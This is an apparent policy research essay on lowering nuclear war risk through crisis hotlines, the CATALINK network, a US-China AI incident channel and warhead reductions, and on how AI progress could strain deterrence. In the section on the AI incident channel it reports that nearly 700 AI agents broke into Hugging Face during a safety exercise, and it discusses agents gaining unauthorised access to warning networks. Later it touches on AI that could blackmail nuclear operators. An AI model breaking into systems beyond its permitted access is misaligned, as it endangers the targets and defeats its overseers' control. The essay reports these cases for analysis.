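Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, said the Washington-Moscow line had "proved invaluable in major crises." This is hard to check because neither government has published a list of when it used the line, and officials choose what to declassify. Nobody can know how the 1967 crisis would have gone without it. When countries with hotlines settle crises peacefully, the cause may be better relations rather than the hotline, as with treaties. Founders Pledge suggests testing hotlines in war games, giving a working line to some groups of players and not others,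 but knew of no such experiment in 2023. It is unsure whether hotlines lower or raise the risk of escalation.

The cases do support the narrower conclusion that a hotline helps when one government knows a specific fact, wants its rival to know it, and can offer some way to check it. These conditions held for Johnson's warplanes and, if the story is right, for the stray missile in 1984. Hotlines do little when leaders want incompatible things or one of them has decided to stay silent.

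Hotlines might be worth most after a nuclear war has started. Schelling pointed out that two sides struggle to agree on a limit if they can communicate only through what they attack. Each may want to stop after one exchange, but neither can tell whether the other has paused to offer a truce or to reload. Existing lines may not survive long enough to help, however. Desmond Ball, an Australian defence scholar, wrote in 1991 that the Washington-Moscow link was not designed to survive a war, and its terminals are in or near the places an enemy would hit first. The technical details are secret, so his assessment may be out of date.

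Founders Pledge gives a rough estimate of how many lives a hotline that survived attack could save. It assumes a 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war, and that one war in five escalates from a limited war that kills 1 million people to a total war that kills 1 billion. If the line prevented one in a thousand of these escalations, the chance of escalation would fall from 20 to 19.98 per cent, and the line would save about 2,000 lives a year on average. The one in a thousand is a guess, so the estimate shows only that even a tiny effect would be worth having. If the line instead made escalation more likely by the same amount, about 2,000 more people would die each year on average.

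### CATALINK

CATALINK is the Institute for Security and Technology's design for a last-resort network that would link the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. It has three parts. The Puck is a simple, secure device that a leader uses to send and receive messages. The Broker connects the Puck to whatever means of transmission is available. The Resilient Omnifrequency Crisis Communications System is a global network that would run permanently, so nobody would have to switch it on in an emergency.

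The network would be a mesh, in which each relay can pass a message to several others instead of along one fixed route. If a message has to pass through five relays, each with an 80 per cent chance of surviving an attack, a single route survives 33 per cent of the time. With six separate routes, at least one survives 91 per cent of the time. Using many radio frequencies adds protection, because jamming rarely blocks all of them at once. But a software flaw shared by all the relays, or an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in space, could undo much of the benefit.

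The institute announced a working group on resilient crisis communications in December 2025, but in March 2026 it still described CATALINK as a blueprint. The Swiss and German foreign ministries support the project, but none of the sponsors the institute names has nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed governments would have to put a foreign-designed device on their leaders' desks. Each would want proof that the device had no hidden way for a rival to listen in, so the engineers would probably have to publish the whole design.

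The Washington-Moscow line had three publicly known upgrades in its first 59 years. That suggests a chance of about 5 per cent a year, or roughly a 23 per cent chance of at least one upgrade in any five years. Those upgrades involved two governments that already had a line. CATALINK would need nine governments, including some that barely speak to one another, so its chances are surely lower.

In February 2026 the institute ran an exercise in Geneva in which diplomats and engineers played four fictional nuclear-armed states whose undersea cables had failed. As more equipment broke down, the players could not tell accidents from deliberate deception. Some turned to social media and public speeches, which others distrusted. Messages through intermediaries were more credible but slow. These findings are preliminary, the institute wants to build the network, and a scenario built around failing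 communications was bound to make such failures look dangerous. Still, mistaking breakdown for sabotage, or sabotage for breakdown, is a real problem, and a network with many routes would reduce it.

### Speed and forgery in the middle case

A hotline exchange could take longer than a president would have to decide whether to launch under attack. Suppose the president takes two minutes to write a question, translators take one, the other leader needs five to reach the terminal, and writing and translating the answer takes three, for a total of eleven minutes. AI translation might save a minute or two, but it wouldn't bring the other leader to the terminal any sooner. A duty officer with standing permission to say whether his side had launched could reply in perhaps three minutes, and a government that had given up launch under attack could wait for the other leader's answer.

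AI also makes it easier to impersonate the person at the other end of the line. The institute's workshop report cites a Russian prankster who fooled Andrzej Duda, then Poland's president, by posing as the UN secretary-general. The 2020 call seems to have relied on acting rather than AI, so it suggests that leaders are easy to fool even without it. Software can now copy a voice or face convincingly, so a forger no longer needs to be or hire a talented mimic.

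Engineers protect against forgery with digital signatures. Each government's device creates a pair of matching numbers called keys. The private key never leaves the device, and officials hand over the public key in person well before any crisis. The device combines each message with the private key to produce a short code, the signature, and the receiving device uses the public key to check that the code fits the text. If anyone changes a single letter, the check fails, and nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. Each message also carries a time and a serial number, so a forger cannot record a genuine message and resend it later. The 1963 line used a simpler form of the same idea. Each side encoded its messages with secret tapes that it had delivered through its embassy in the other's capital.

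A signature proves which device sent a message, but not that the leader was holding it, that nobody was threatening him, or that what he wrote is true. A second check, such as a code word that only the two leaders know, would help if the device were stolen. An intruder who got into the device could do more harm than an ordinary forger, because the receiver would trust the false message. This is a reason to keep the device as simple as possible, with no camera, no apps and no connection to other computers.

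Easy forgery also weakens the best argument against new hotlines. Founders Pledge noted in 2023 that hotlines no longer stand out for their speed, since leaders can call each other on ordinary phones, as Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un could after exchanging numbers. It thought encrypted apps might make such calls easier to trust. But encryption on a personal phone only keeps outsiders from listening and doesn't show that the voice is real. If leaders come to doubt every unexpected call, a verified line would again give them something they can't get elsewhere. It should carry text first, because text is easier to sign and translate.

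AI could also defend the channel, for example by spotting intruders or rerouting messages around damage. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable ranked uses of AI in directing nuclear forces by risk. They rated automated launch authority the riskiest, and more resilient communications and signalling, like CATALINK, the least risky.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

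On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two texts nearly match, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI.

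The channel is mainly for accidents in which AI systems do something their owners did not intend. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that he expects the channel to be used when, for example, an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders.

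The channel could reduce nuclear risk in that last case. If an American AI agent wandered into a Chinese warning network, Chinese officers would probably see a cyberattack and might suspect preparations for a nuclear strike. A quick, detailed warning could correct that impression, but only if the sender knew what had happened. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to the technical report it published in August. A delay of a week would be far too long in a nuclear crisis. A government could also blame a deliberate intrusion on a runaway AI, so the message would need details that help the victim find and remove the intruder.

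Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is working. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and described the channel as agreed, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. After the two presidents met on 19 November, China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always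 Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

At the three-way summit on the same day, Xi went further and called for regular high-level exchanges between the three countries, open channels at all levels, and "mechanisms for crisis communication and crisis prevention", according to TASS's *China, Russia, and the US should maintain regular high-level exchanges*. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that he also wanted them to consult before acting on major sensitive issues. The joint declaration includes none of these proposals.

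The proposal matters because China has been the hardest of the three to reach in a crisis, but it may offer less than it seems to. Xi may mean meetings at which leaders settle disputes early, and China, which objects to American patrols near its coast, could use a duty to consult to object to each one. Washington could easily test the proposal by suggesting a weekly call between duty officers and counting how many China answers, especially in weeks when the two governments are quarrelling. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar case for building a habit of talking first.

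### Cost, lead time and possible harm

Hotlines are cheap. The United States expects to spend nearly $1 trillion on its nuclear forces over the next decade, so even a billion-dollar hotline network would add about 0.1 per cent to that total. Most improvements would cost far less, since the main links already exist and the remaining work is to staff them, practise using them and authorise people to answer.

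Hotline measures take anywhere from weeks to many years to set up. The 1963 line took ten weeks, and two governments could agree on launch notices or standing permission for duty officers within a year. Adding signatures to an existing line might take a year or two. CATALINK would probably take five years or more, if it happens at all.

Hotlines can do harm. A leader could use one to stall while preparing an attack, or might take more risks because he expects to be able to explain himself later. An unanswered call or a line that suddenly went dead could look like a sign of war. Founders Pledge raises the possibility that leaders fight more cautiously when they are unsure they can communicate. These dangers seem smaller than the benefit, because a government can keep its forces just as ready to retaliate while it talks. Regular test calls and a second communication route would make silence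 less alarming.

Given the record of unanswered calls, the surveyed superforecasters' estimate that a network of all nuclear-armed states would cut risk by 15 per cent is more believable than the experts' estimate of 25 per cent. Even the lower figure assumes leaders would use the network. But a cut of only 10 per cent, starting after a year, would still remove about 0.35 percentage points of risk in the middle case. The United States and China should start with launch notices and weekly calls, which would show whether the other side answers before either government pays for a network built to survive a nuclear war.

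## Warhead reductions

Warhead reductions matter most if hotlines fail to prevent a war that neither side wants, because a war fought with fewer weapons would kill fewer people. They can also raise or lower the chance of war, depending on which weapons a state gives up.

### Deaths by the size of the war

Nuclear explosions kill people directly, and the fires they start could kill many more through famine. Soot from burning cities could rise above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Crops would fail in countries far from the fighting. Scientists call this nuclear winter. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues have done much of the recent research on it. In 2022 they combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the toll of six hypothetical wars in which every weapon hits an urban area.

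| Weapons used | Explosive power of each (kilotons) | Soot in the upper atmosphere (million tonnes) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 | 255 |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 | 926 |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 | 5,341 |

The first five rows cover wars between India and Pakistan. In the last row, the targets are in the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and Britain. The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock.

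The famine estimates fall much more slowly than the number of weapons. Cutting the number of weapons by nearly nine-tenths, from 4,400 to 500, only about halves the number of people without food. Cutting it from 500 to 250 reduces the number without food by another 17 per cent. On these figures, a treaty that took the United States and Russia from 1,550 deployed warheads each to 1,000 would probably prevent only a small share of the famine deaths in an all-out war on cities. At 250 weapons, replacing 100-kiloton warheads with 15-kiloton ones more than halves the number of people without food.

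A real war would probably burn fewer cities per warhead than the table assumes. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is a research review by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. It estimates that a state would use about half of its stockpile and aim mostly at targets outside cities, and it proposes that researchers model wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and a single explosion. If states use half of their warheads, cutting a stockpile by 1,000 would mean about 500 fewer used in a war. The benefit also depends on which targets planners drop. A state that can no longer cover its rival's silos might aim its remaining warheads at cities.

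### The dispute over soot

The committee did not estimate deaths for any of its scenarios. It concluded that larger wars would cause more severe and longer-lasting environmental damage, but that the effect of soot on sunlight levels off in the largest wars. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how societies would respond.

The main challenge to Robock's group comes from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated a war with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons, the first row of the table. Their fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million that Robock's group assumes. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather removes it, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they placed 5 million tonnes directly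 at 9 to 13 kilometres, their climate model gave results similar to those of earlier studies. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how much soot the fires would lift to those heights, and much less about how the climate would respond to it.

Robock and others objected that Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that forming clouds release, and stopped the simulation too early. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos researchers ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel and defended their wind speed and the length of the simulation. They agreed that the heat from cloud formation needed more research. They also agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, in which many fires merge and drive smoke upwards, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings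 there are concrete.

The climate effect of a regional nuclear war may depend on how much fuel burns in the cities. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) found no effect on the average global climate if 10 kilograms of fuel burned per square metre of city. With 160 kilograms per square metre and 100 simultaneous fires like the large urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years. Earlier studies had found effects lasting 8 to 15 years. Nobody has good data on how much fuel modern cities contain.

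Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, notes that outsiders can't easily get the Los Alamos data and code, and that many of the studies predicting severe effects share the same underlying simulations. Researchers at the University of Exeter have since used a different climate model to simulate a small nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia, and found years of severe disruption. Their work reduces the reliance on shared simulations, but a new climate model cannot settle how much soot the fires would lift.

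Famine also depends on politics. Jehn, who wrote his review with a group that researches emergency foods, cites modelling in which continued trade and rapid adaptation prevent many or even all of the famine deaths. Robock's group similarly found that there would be enough food for everyone, even with 47 million tonnes of soot, if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world. Governments are unlikely to manage this after a nuclear war.

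We can value a cut without settling the dispute over the famine estimates. On the table's figures, a cut that reduced a war from 4,400 weapons to 500 would spare about 2.8 billion people from famine and 196 million from being killed directly. The second number is rough because the two wars hit different countries. Someone who gives the famine estimates only a one in ten chance of being right, and otherwise expects no famine, should still expect the cut to spare about 280 million people from famine. If a war on that scale has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, the cut would save an average of nearly half a million lives a year, counting both famine and direct deaths.

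### Force size and survival

A smaller force is easier to destroy completely. The table repeats the earlier survival calculation for different force sizes, again assuming that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others.

| Launchers | Chance that none survives, at 95% against each | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 13% | 82% |
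| 400 | Almost zero | 2% | 67% |

If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, cutting a state's force from 400 launchers to 100 barely raises its risk of losing them all. If the attacker's chance is 99 per cent, the same cut raises that risk from 2 to 37 per cent.

If an attacker had a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, a state would need about 3,900 launchers to keep the risk of losing them all to 2 per cent. Making each launcher harder to hit would work much better. A force of 200 launchers that each have a 2 per cent chance of surviving is about as safe as 400 that each have a 1 per cent chance, so netting or decoys that doubled a launcher's chance would be worth about as much as doubling the force. A larger force helps least if a single method, such as a cyberattack, could disable every launcher at once.

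### Warheads per missile

Treaties usually count warheads, but cutting the same number of warheads in different ways can have opposite effects on stability. Suppose two rivals each have 400 silo missiles with three warheads apiece, and two warheads aimed at the same silo have a 96 per cent chance of destroying it. One side attacks as many of the other's silos as it can, using two warheads on each.

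| Force on each side | Warheads on each side | Missiles the attacker has left | Warheads the victim has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 missiles with three warheads | 1,200 | 133 | 48 |
| 400 missiles with one warhead | 400 | 0 | 208 |
| 132 missiles with three warheads | 396 | 44 | 16 |
| 132 missiles with one warhead | 132 | 0 | 69 |

Removing two warheads from every missile eliminates two-thirds of the arsenal and more than quadruples what the victim has left after an attack, whereas removing two-thirds of the missiles eliminates about as many warheads but cuts what the victim has left by two-thirds. Even the smallest force in the table, with about a ninth of the original warheads, leaves the victim with more than the original force did. The advantage comes from lowering the ratio of attacking warheads to targets, so it would shrink if the attacker could also use accurate submarine missiles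 against the silos.

The same logic applies at sea. Suppose a navy has four submarines on patrol, each carrying 100 warheads, and wants to halve the total number of warheads. It could keep four boats with 50 warheads each or two boats with 100 each. If an attacker has an even chance of sinking each boat, the chance of losing all of them is 6 per cent with four and 25 per cent with two.

The most stabilizing cuts take warheads off missiles and leave the missiles in place. U.S. silo missiles already carry one warhead each, so the United States would keep its 400 spare warheads in storage. Russia would remove warheads from silo missiles that carry several. It has a reason to resist, because loading many warheads on each missile is a cheaper way to match American numbers than building more missiles.

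These cuts are also the easiest to reverse. Knox (2026) estimates in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a Union of Concerned Scientists paper, that the United States and Russia could deploy hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Dismantling the removed warheads would make the cuts last, but inspectors would have to follow individual warheads through storage and destruction, which is harder than counting silos.

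### New START's timetable

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev announced in April 2009 that they wanted a new treaty, and formal negotiations began on 24 April, according to the US Department of Defense. They signed New START on 8 April 2010. The US Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. The United States and Russia both met its limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018).

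New START's limits took full effect nearly eight years after signature and almost nine years after the first formal talks. They then applied for eight years, but on-site inspections continued for only about the first two. The treaty's negotiators had advantages that their successors would lack, including an existing treaty with tested inspection rules and a fairly friendly Russian government.

The seven years allowed for reductions were a political choice. Crews took 450 American missiles off alert within days in 1991, and removing warheads takes longer, but not seven years. The countries made some cuts before the deadline, so part of the benefit came early. Negotiation and ratification are harder to speed up and took almost two years even under good conditions.

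In the worked example's middle case, the window closes after 15 years, and a treaty that took as long as New START to come fully into force would be in full effect for about six of them. If it cut the yearly risk by 20 per cent, as the surveyed experts estimate a successor would, it would lower the total risk by about 0.31 percentage points.

### Freezes and informal caps

A government can stop adding weapons much sooner than it can remove them. Putin proposed such a step when he offered to keep New START's limits for another year. Foreign minister Sergey Lavrov described the extra year as a cooling-off period in which the two countries could prepare for more substantive talks, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026). In February 2026, Axios reported that negotiators had discussed observing the limits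 informally for at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times. Trump accepted neither a formal extension nor informal observance.

In December 2026 the Arms Control Association proposed a broader freeze. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain would stop enlarging their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to add warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have. Meanwhile, the United States and Russia would negotiate a successor to New START.

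A freeze would stop arsenals from growing, but it would not make a war today any less deadly. The growth it prevents could be large if Knox is right about how fast deployed forces could double. In the middle case, a freeze that started within a year and lasted the whole 14 years would match the treaty's 0.31 points by removing only about 9 per cent of the yearly risk. Informal promises rarely last that long, so a freeze makes more sense as a bridge to a treaty.

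Verification is the main problem with warhead reductions. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the number of warheads on each missile, which matters most for stability. Weaver (2025) argues in the Atlantic Council brief *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?* that the United States should not accept limits it can't check, and says that Russia has violated at least nine arms control agreements under Putin.

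The Moscow Treaty of 2002 is a precedent for a cap without its own inspections. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads and, as Weaver points out, contained no verification provisions. But inspections under an older treaty, START I, continued until December 2009, so the two governments were not relying on trust. No existing treaty would provide inspections to support a freeze agreed today.

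Cheating on a freeze would gain a state little. If Russia secretly put 200 extra warheads on its missiles, it would have about an eighth more warheads deployed on missiles but would still be unable to find American submarines. The United States could load its own stored warheads once it found out. An imperfectly verified freeze is therefore safer for a government than an imperfectly verified cut to very low numbers.

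China would find the proposed freeze hardest to accept. It has about 620 warheads, while the United States has roughly 3,700 in its usable stockpile. China refused in February to join disarmament talks because of that gap. Taken literally, the promise not to add warheads would also stop China from arming most of its 300 or so new silos, while American and Russian missiles kept the warheads they already carry. Leaving those silos unarmed would be good for stability, because China could not launch most of its force on a false alarm, but China would want something in return.

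### The case for larger forces

Those who want more American warheads begin their argument with the number of rivals. Weaver writes that the United States is now likely to face two nuclear peers, whereas New START was based on the assumption of one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio says that China's stockpile has grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 and is on course to pass 1,000 by 2030. Schneider, a former Pentagon official now at the National Institute for Public Policy, agrees in *No Extension of the New START Treaty* (2026) that Trump was right to turn down Putin's offer.

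How many extra warheads the United States needs for a second rival depends on what they are for. If American planners want to destroy China's weapons as well as Russia's, aiming two warheads at each of 300 new Chinese silos takes 600, about a third of deployed American warheads. If they want only to be able to retaliate, they need far fewer. A second attacker could aim more warheads at American silos but would not make American submarines easier to find, and the estimated 485 warheads at sea could still do terrible damage to both Russia and China.

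The strongest argument for planning against Russia and China at once is that a war with Russia could use up weapons needed to deter China afterwards. But this supports keeping a reserve, which the United States already has in storage, more than deploying that reserve on silo missiles. Kimball, in *Nuclear arms control and disarmament after New START*, replies that deploying more nuclear weapons will not make anyone safer. The August 2026 preview of American guidance slightly supports his position, since a shift away from destroying enemy weapons would shorten the list of targets.

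Fear of AI-aided targeting gives every nuclear-armed state a reason to build more weapons. A government that wants ten launchers to survive on average needs 200 if it thinks an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If better sensors convince it that the chance is 99 per cent, it needs 1,000. This argument is serious for a small nuclear power, because its force may be nearly small enough for an attacker to destroy entirely. It is much weaker for the United States and Russia, whose submarines and mobile missiles would each take a separate breakthrough to target.

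### Offsetting reactions

Rivals react to changes in force size, and their reactions can cancel the intended benefit. Matthew Gentzel, who helps run nuclear grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, calls this risk compensation in *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible* (The Latecomer). He thinks if the United States destroyed all its nuclear weapons overnight, a nuclear war might be less destructive but the overall risk of global war would probably rise. He also doubts that doubling the American arsenal in response to China would strengthen deterrence more than it would increase destructive power, instability and arms racing.

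Adding warheads to silo-based missiles can reduce the number of warheads that survive an attack. At present, a Russian attack with two warheads on each of 400 American silos would leave about 16 missiles and 16 warheads, if Russian missiles were as accurate as American ones. Suppose the United States put a second warhead on each missile, adding 400 in total. The silos would become more valuable targets, and Russia might aim a third warhead at each, raising its chance of destroying a silo to 99.2 per cent. About three missiles would survive, carrying six warheads. Russia already deploys enough missile warheads to aim three at each silo.

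One-sided cuts have a mixed record. The Soviet Union quickly matched George H. W. Bush's withdrawals of 1991, although relations were improving fast and both sides wanted to shed the weapons. Between 2018 and 2026 the United States stayed within New START's limits while China roughly tripled its arsenal. When the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, a senior American arms control diplomat, said that an era of "U.S. unilateral restraint" had ended, according to the Los Angeles Times. China's growth may mean that American restraint does little to hold a rival back, but it is equally consistent with China reacting to American missile defences and accurate weapons, neither of which New START limited in a way that would have reassured Beijing.

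Gentzel's examples are mostly thought experiments and analogies, so we cannot infer from them how large the reactions would be. The risk is lowest for cuts that don't give a rival a new opportunity. Taking spare warheads off silo missiles makes those silos less worth attacking, while scrapping submarines makes the rest easier to destroy. Smaller warheads are harder to judge because they would start fewer fires but might tempt leaders to use them, a worry Gentzel also raises about weapons a hundred times weaker than today's.

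### Which cuts survive the fear of AI-aided targeting

Some reductions are still worthwhile in the middle case, where no state can reliably disarm another but several will worry that one soon could. Cutting the number of warheads on each silo missile remains attractive, especially if both sides do it, because an attacker would have fewer warheads to hit the same number of silos. Cuts to the most accurate silo-killing weapons are also worth pursuing because they directly reduce what each side fears. A freeze on warhead loading would make sense for the same reason.

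Dismantling retired warheads does not threaten any country's second-strike capability, but it does little to limit damage. Governments will be slower to dismantle usable spares because they will see them as insurance against a rival's breakthrough. An agreement could let both sides keep their spares for now but require them to count them.

Fear of better tracking blocks almost all cuts in launchers. A government that expects it will want more submarines and missile trucks, or at least refuse to scrap any. North Korea, Pakistan and India, with 60 to 190 warheads each, would have the strongest reasons to refuse, as would Britain, which depends on a few submarines. American and Russian cuts to a few hundred warheads would also be difficult while China's arsenal is growing and the United States is expanding missile defences, because a defence that can stop ten missiles matters more when fewer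 missiles survive a first strike.

China is a special case because it has more silos than warheads ready to put in them. If an attacker can't tell which silos hold armed missiles, it has to target all of them, so empty silos protect the armed ones. A US-China agreement should therefore limit warheads and let China keep its silos, even though silos are easier to count from space.

AI might also make some launcher cuts possible. Gentzel suggests that states could use it to hide their forces better and so safely keep fewer weapons. If concealment doubled each launcher's chance of surviving an attack, a state could halve its force without losing security. But he adds that a government might still build more weapons if it feared that a rival could defeat its concealment software. States can test their concealment only against their own trackers, so few will trust it enough to scrap launchers.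 They would be more willing if the agreement to cut launchers also limited the missiles and interceptors that a rival would use to attack.

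## What faster or slower AI progress would change

The case for each measure has so far assumed that more states come to fear AI-aided targeting but none can confidently rely on it. Faster progress could give one state that confidence within a few years. If progress is slower, governments could keep weapons and refuse agreements because of a threat that never arrives.

### How one state could pull far ahead

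The most discussed route to a decisive advantage begins with AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion". They think it could quickly produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Two of their critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that one state could get so far ahead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that months might be enough. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has speculated about doing a decade's research in a year, or even in a month. A state that automated its research six months before its rival would complete five years' worth of work in that time at the first speed, and sixty years' worth at the second.

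These figures cover only ideas, but a disarming attack also needs hardware. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. An AI might design a superb drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, make thousands of small decisions and learn to use the swarm. Pimpale similarly estimates that even a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to turn it into the ability to disarm a rival.

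The rival can use the years the leader spends building new weapons if it notices what the leader is doing. Suppose the leader needs three years, and the rival notices after one year and needs eighteen months to hide its forces better. The rival is then ready six months early. But if the leader's breakthrough is software that analyses data the leader already collects, the leader might need only six months. The rival might not notice for two years and would still need eighteen months to respond, which would leave its forces exposed for three years.

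*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that China would probably have time to notice and respond if the jump to superintelligence took months to years. An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could still surprise China, though that would break with a fairly steady trend.

### Why nuclear deterrence still decides who gains

The state that builds the best AI will not necessarily dominate the others. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that deterrence is the most important element of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They reason that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, because its rivals can still destroy its cities. If AGI breaks deterrence, they expect the world to become far more dangerous whoever wins, because states will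 take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

Fearon explains the first possibility by comparing war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can win. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and 7 per cent of America's, but its weapons would make invading it very dangerous for either country. Sam Winter-Levy notes in his interview with Rodriguez that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet this gives the United States little power over Russia on questions Russian leaders consider vital.

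A state that leads in AI could still gain a great deal. Nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are very high, which is why American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with AGI to win proxy wars much more easily and perhaps to start more of them. If China won the AI race, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. More than 180 states have no nuclear weapons, and the leader could dominate many of them without attacking another state's nuclear arsenal, unless a nuclear-armed ally was prepared to risk its own cities to defend them.

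Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that alone had superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that such a state could find an enemy's weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure. They point out that warheads are old, simple devices not connected to any network, but accept that AI might attack the systems that carry launch orders.

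Fearon is much more confident that deterrence would survive. If sensors made the oceans transparent, for instance, states could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow. He also objects to people who disagree with him assuming whatever AI capability their argument needs, because if superintelligence could do anything that physics allows, no policy would protect against it, including building it first. That is a fair objection to unlimited speculation, but it doesn't show where the limits are, and he admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear force.

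For the five measures, the disagreement is about probabilities. Fearon considers a decisive advantage very unlikely even if AI advances very fast, so most rapid progress would lead to a crowded and nervous middle case. Hendrycks and Khoja think the nuclear balance could last only a few more years.

### The years before the advantage

If AI progress is fast, the most dangerous period may come before anyone has a decisive advantage, when a state that expects to lose its deterrent still has it.

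Goldstein and Salib list steps such a state might take. It could let more people order a launch, so that killing the leader would not prevent retaliation. It could build a "dead hand" that fired automatically unless officials sent a coded signal at regular intervals. A weak state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which would harm everyone through its effects on the climate and which missile defences could not stop. Goldstein and Salib call these steps extraordinarily dangerous, and the first two would defeat much of the purpose of the measures. Spreading launch authority makes an unauthorised launch easier, and a dead hand works like launch under attack but with no leader who could doubt the alarm.

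A frightened state might also launch a preventive attack on its rival's AI projects, to stop a future threat before an attack on itself is imminent. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Fearon, says that before a preventive attack, leaders must fear or want something enough to consider force, and must also decide that using it would turn out better than waiting. The methods range from hacking and assassination to missile strikes on data centres.

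For the second decision, suppose leaders count being dominated by a rival as a loss of 60 and a nuclear war as a loss of 100. Suppose also that sabotage has an even chance of stopping the rival's project and a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. The expected loss from waiting is 60 multiplied by the chance that the rival gets a decisive advantage. The expected loss from sabotage is 20 for the risk of war, plus 24 multiplied by the same chance, because there is a 40 per cent chance that no war starts and the project survives. Sabotage has the lower expected loss if leaders think the chance of a decisive advantage is above about 56 per cent.

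Lowering the danger of escalation makes sabotage more attractive. If a good hotline cut the chance that sabotage led to nuclear war from 20 to 10 per cent, sabotage would look better than waiting once the chance of domination rose above about 30 per cent. A government that put that chance at 40 per cent would wait without the hotline but attack with it, accepting a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war. This is a reason to pair hotlines with steps that make sabotage less likely to succeed.

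Leaders would act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs were right. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out conditions that raise or lower the pressure for preventive war. The newsletter Import AI interprets the version RAND published as a warning that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Advisers who persuade leaders that AI will transform the world may therefore also persuade them that a rival's lead is intolerable.

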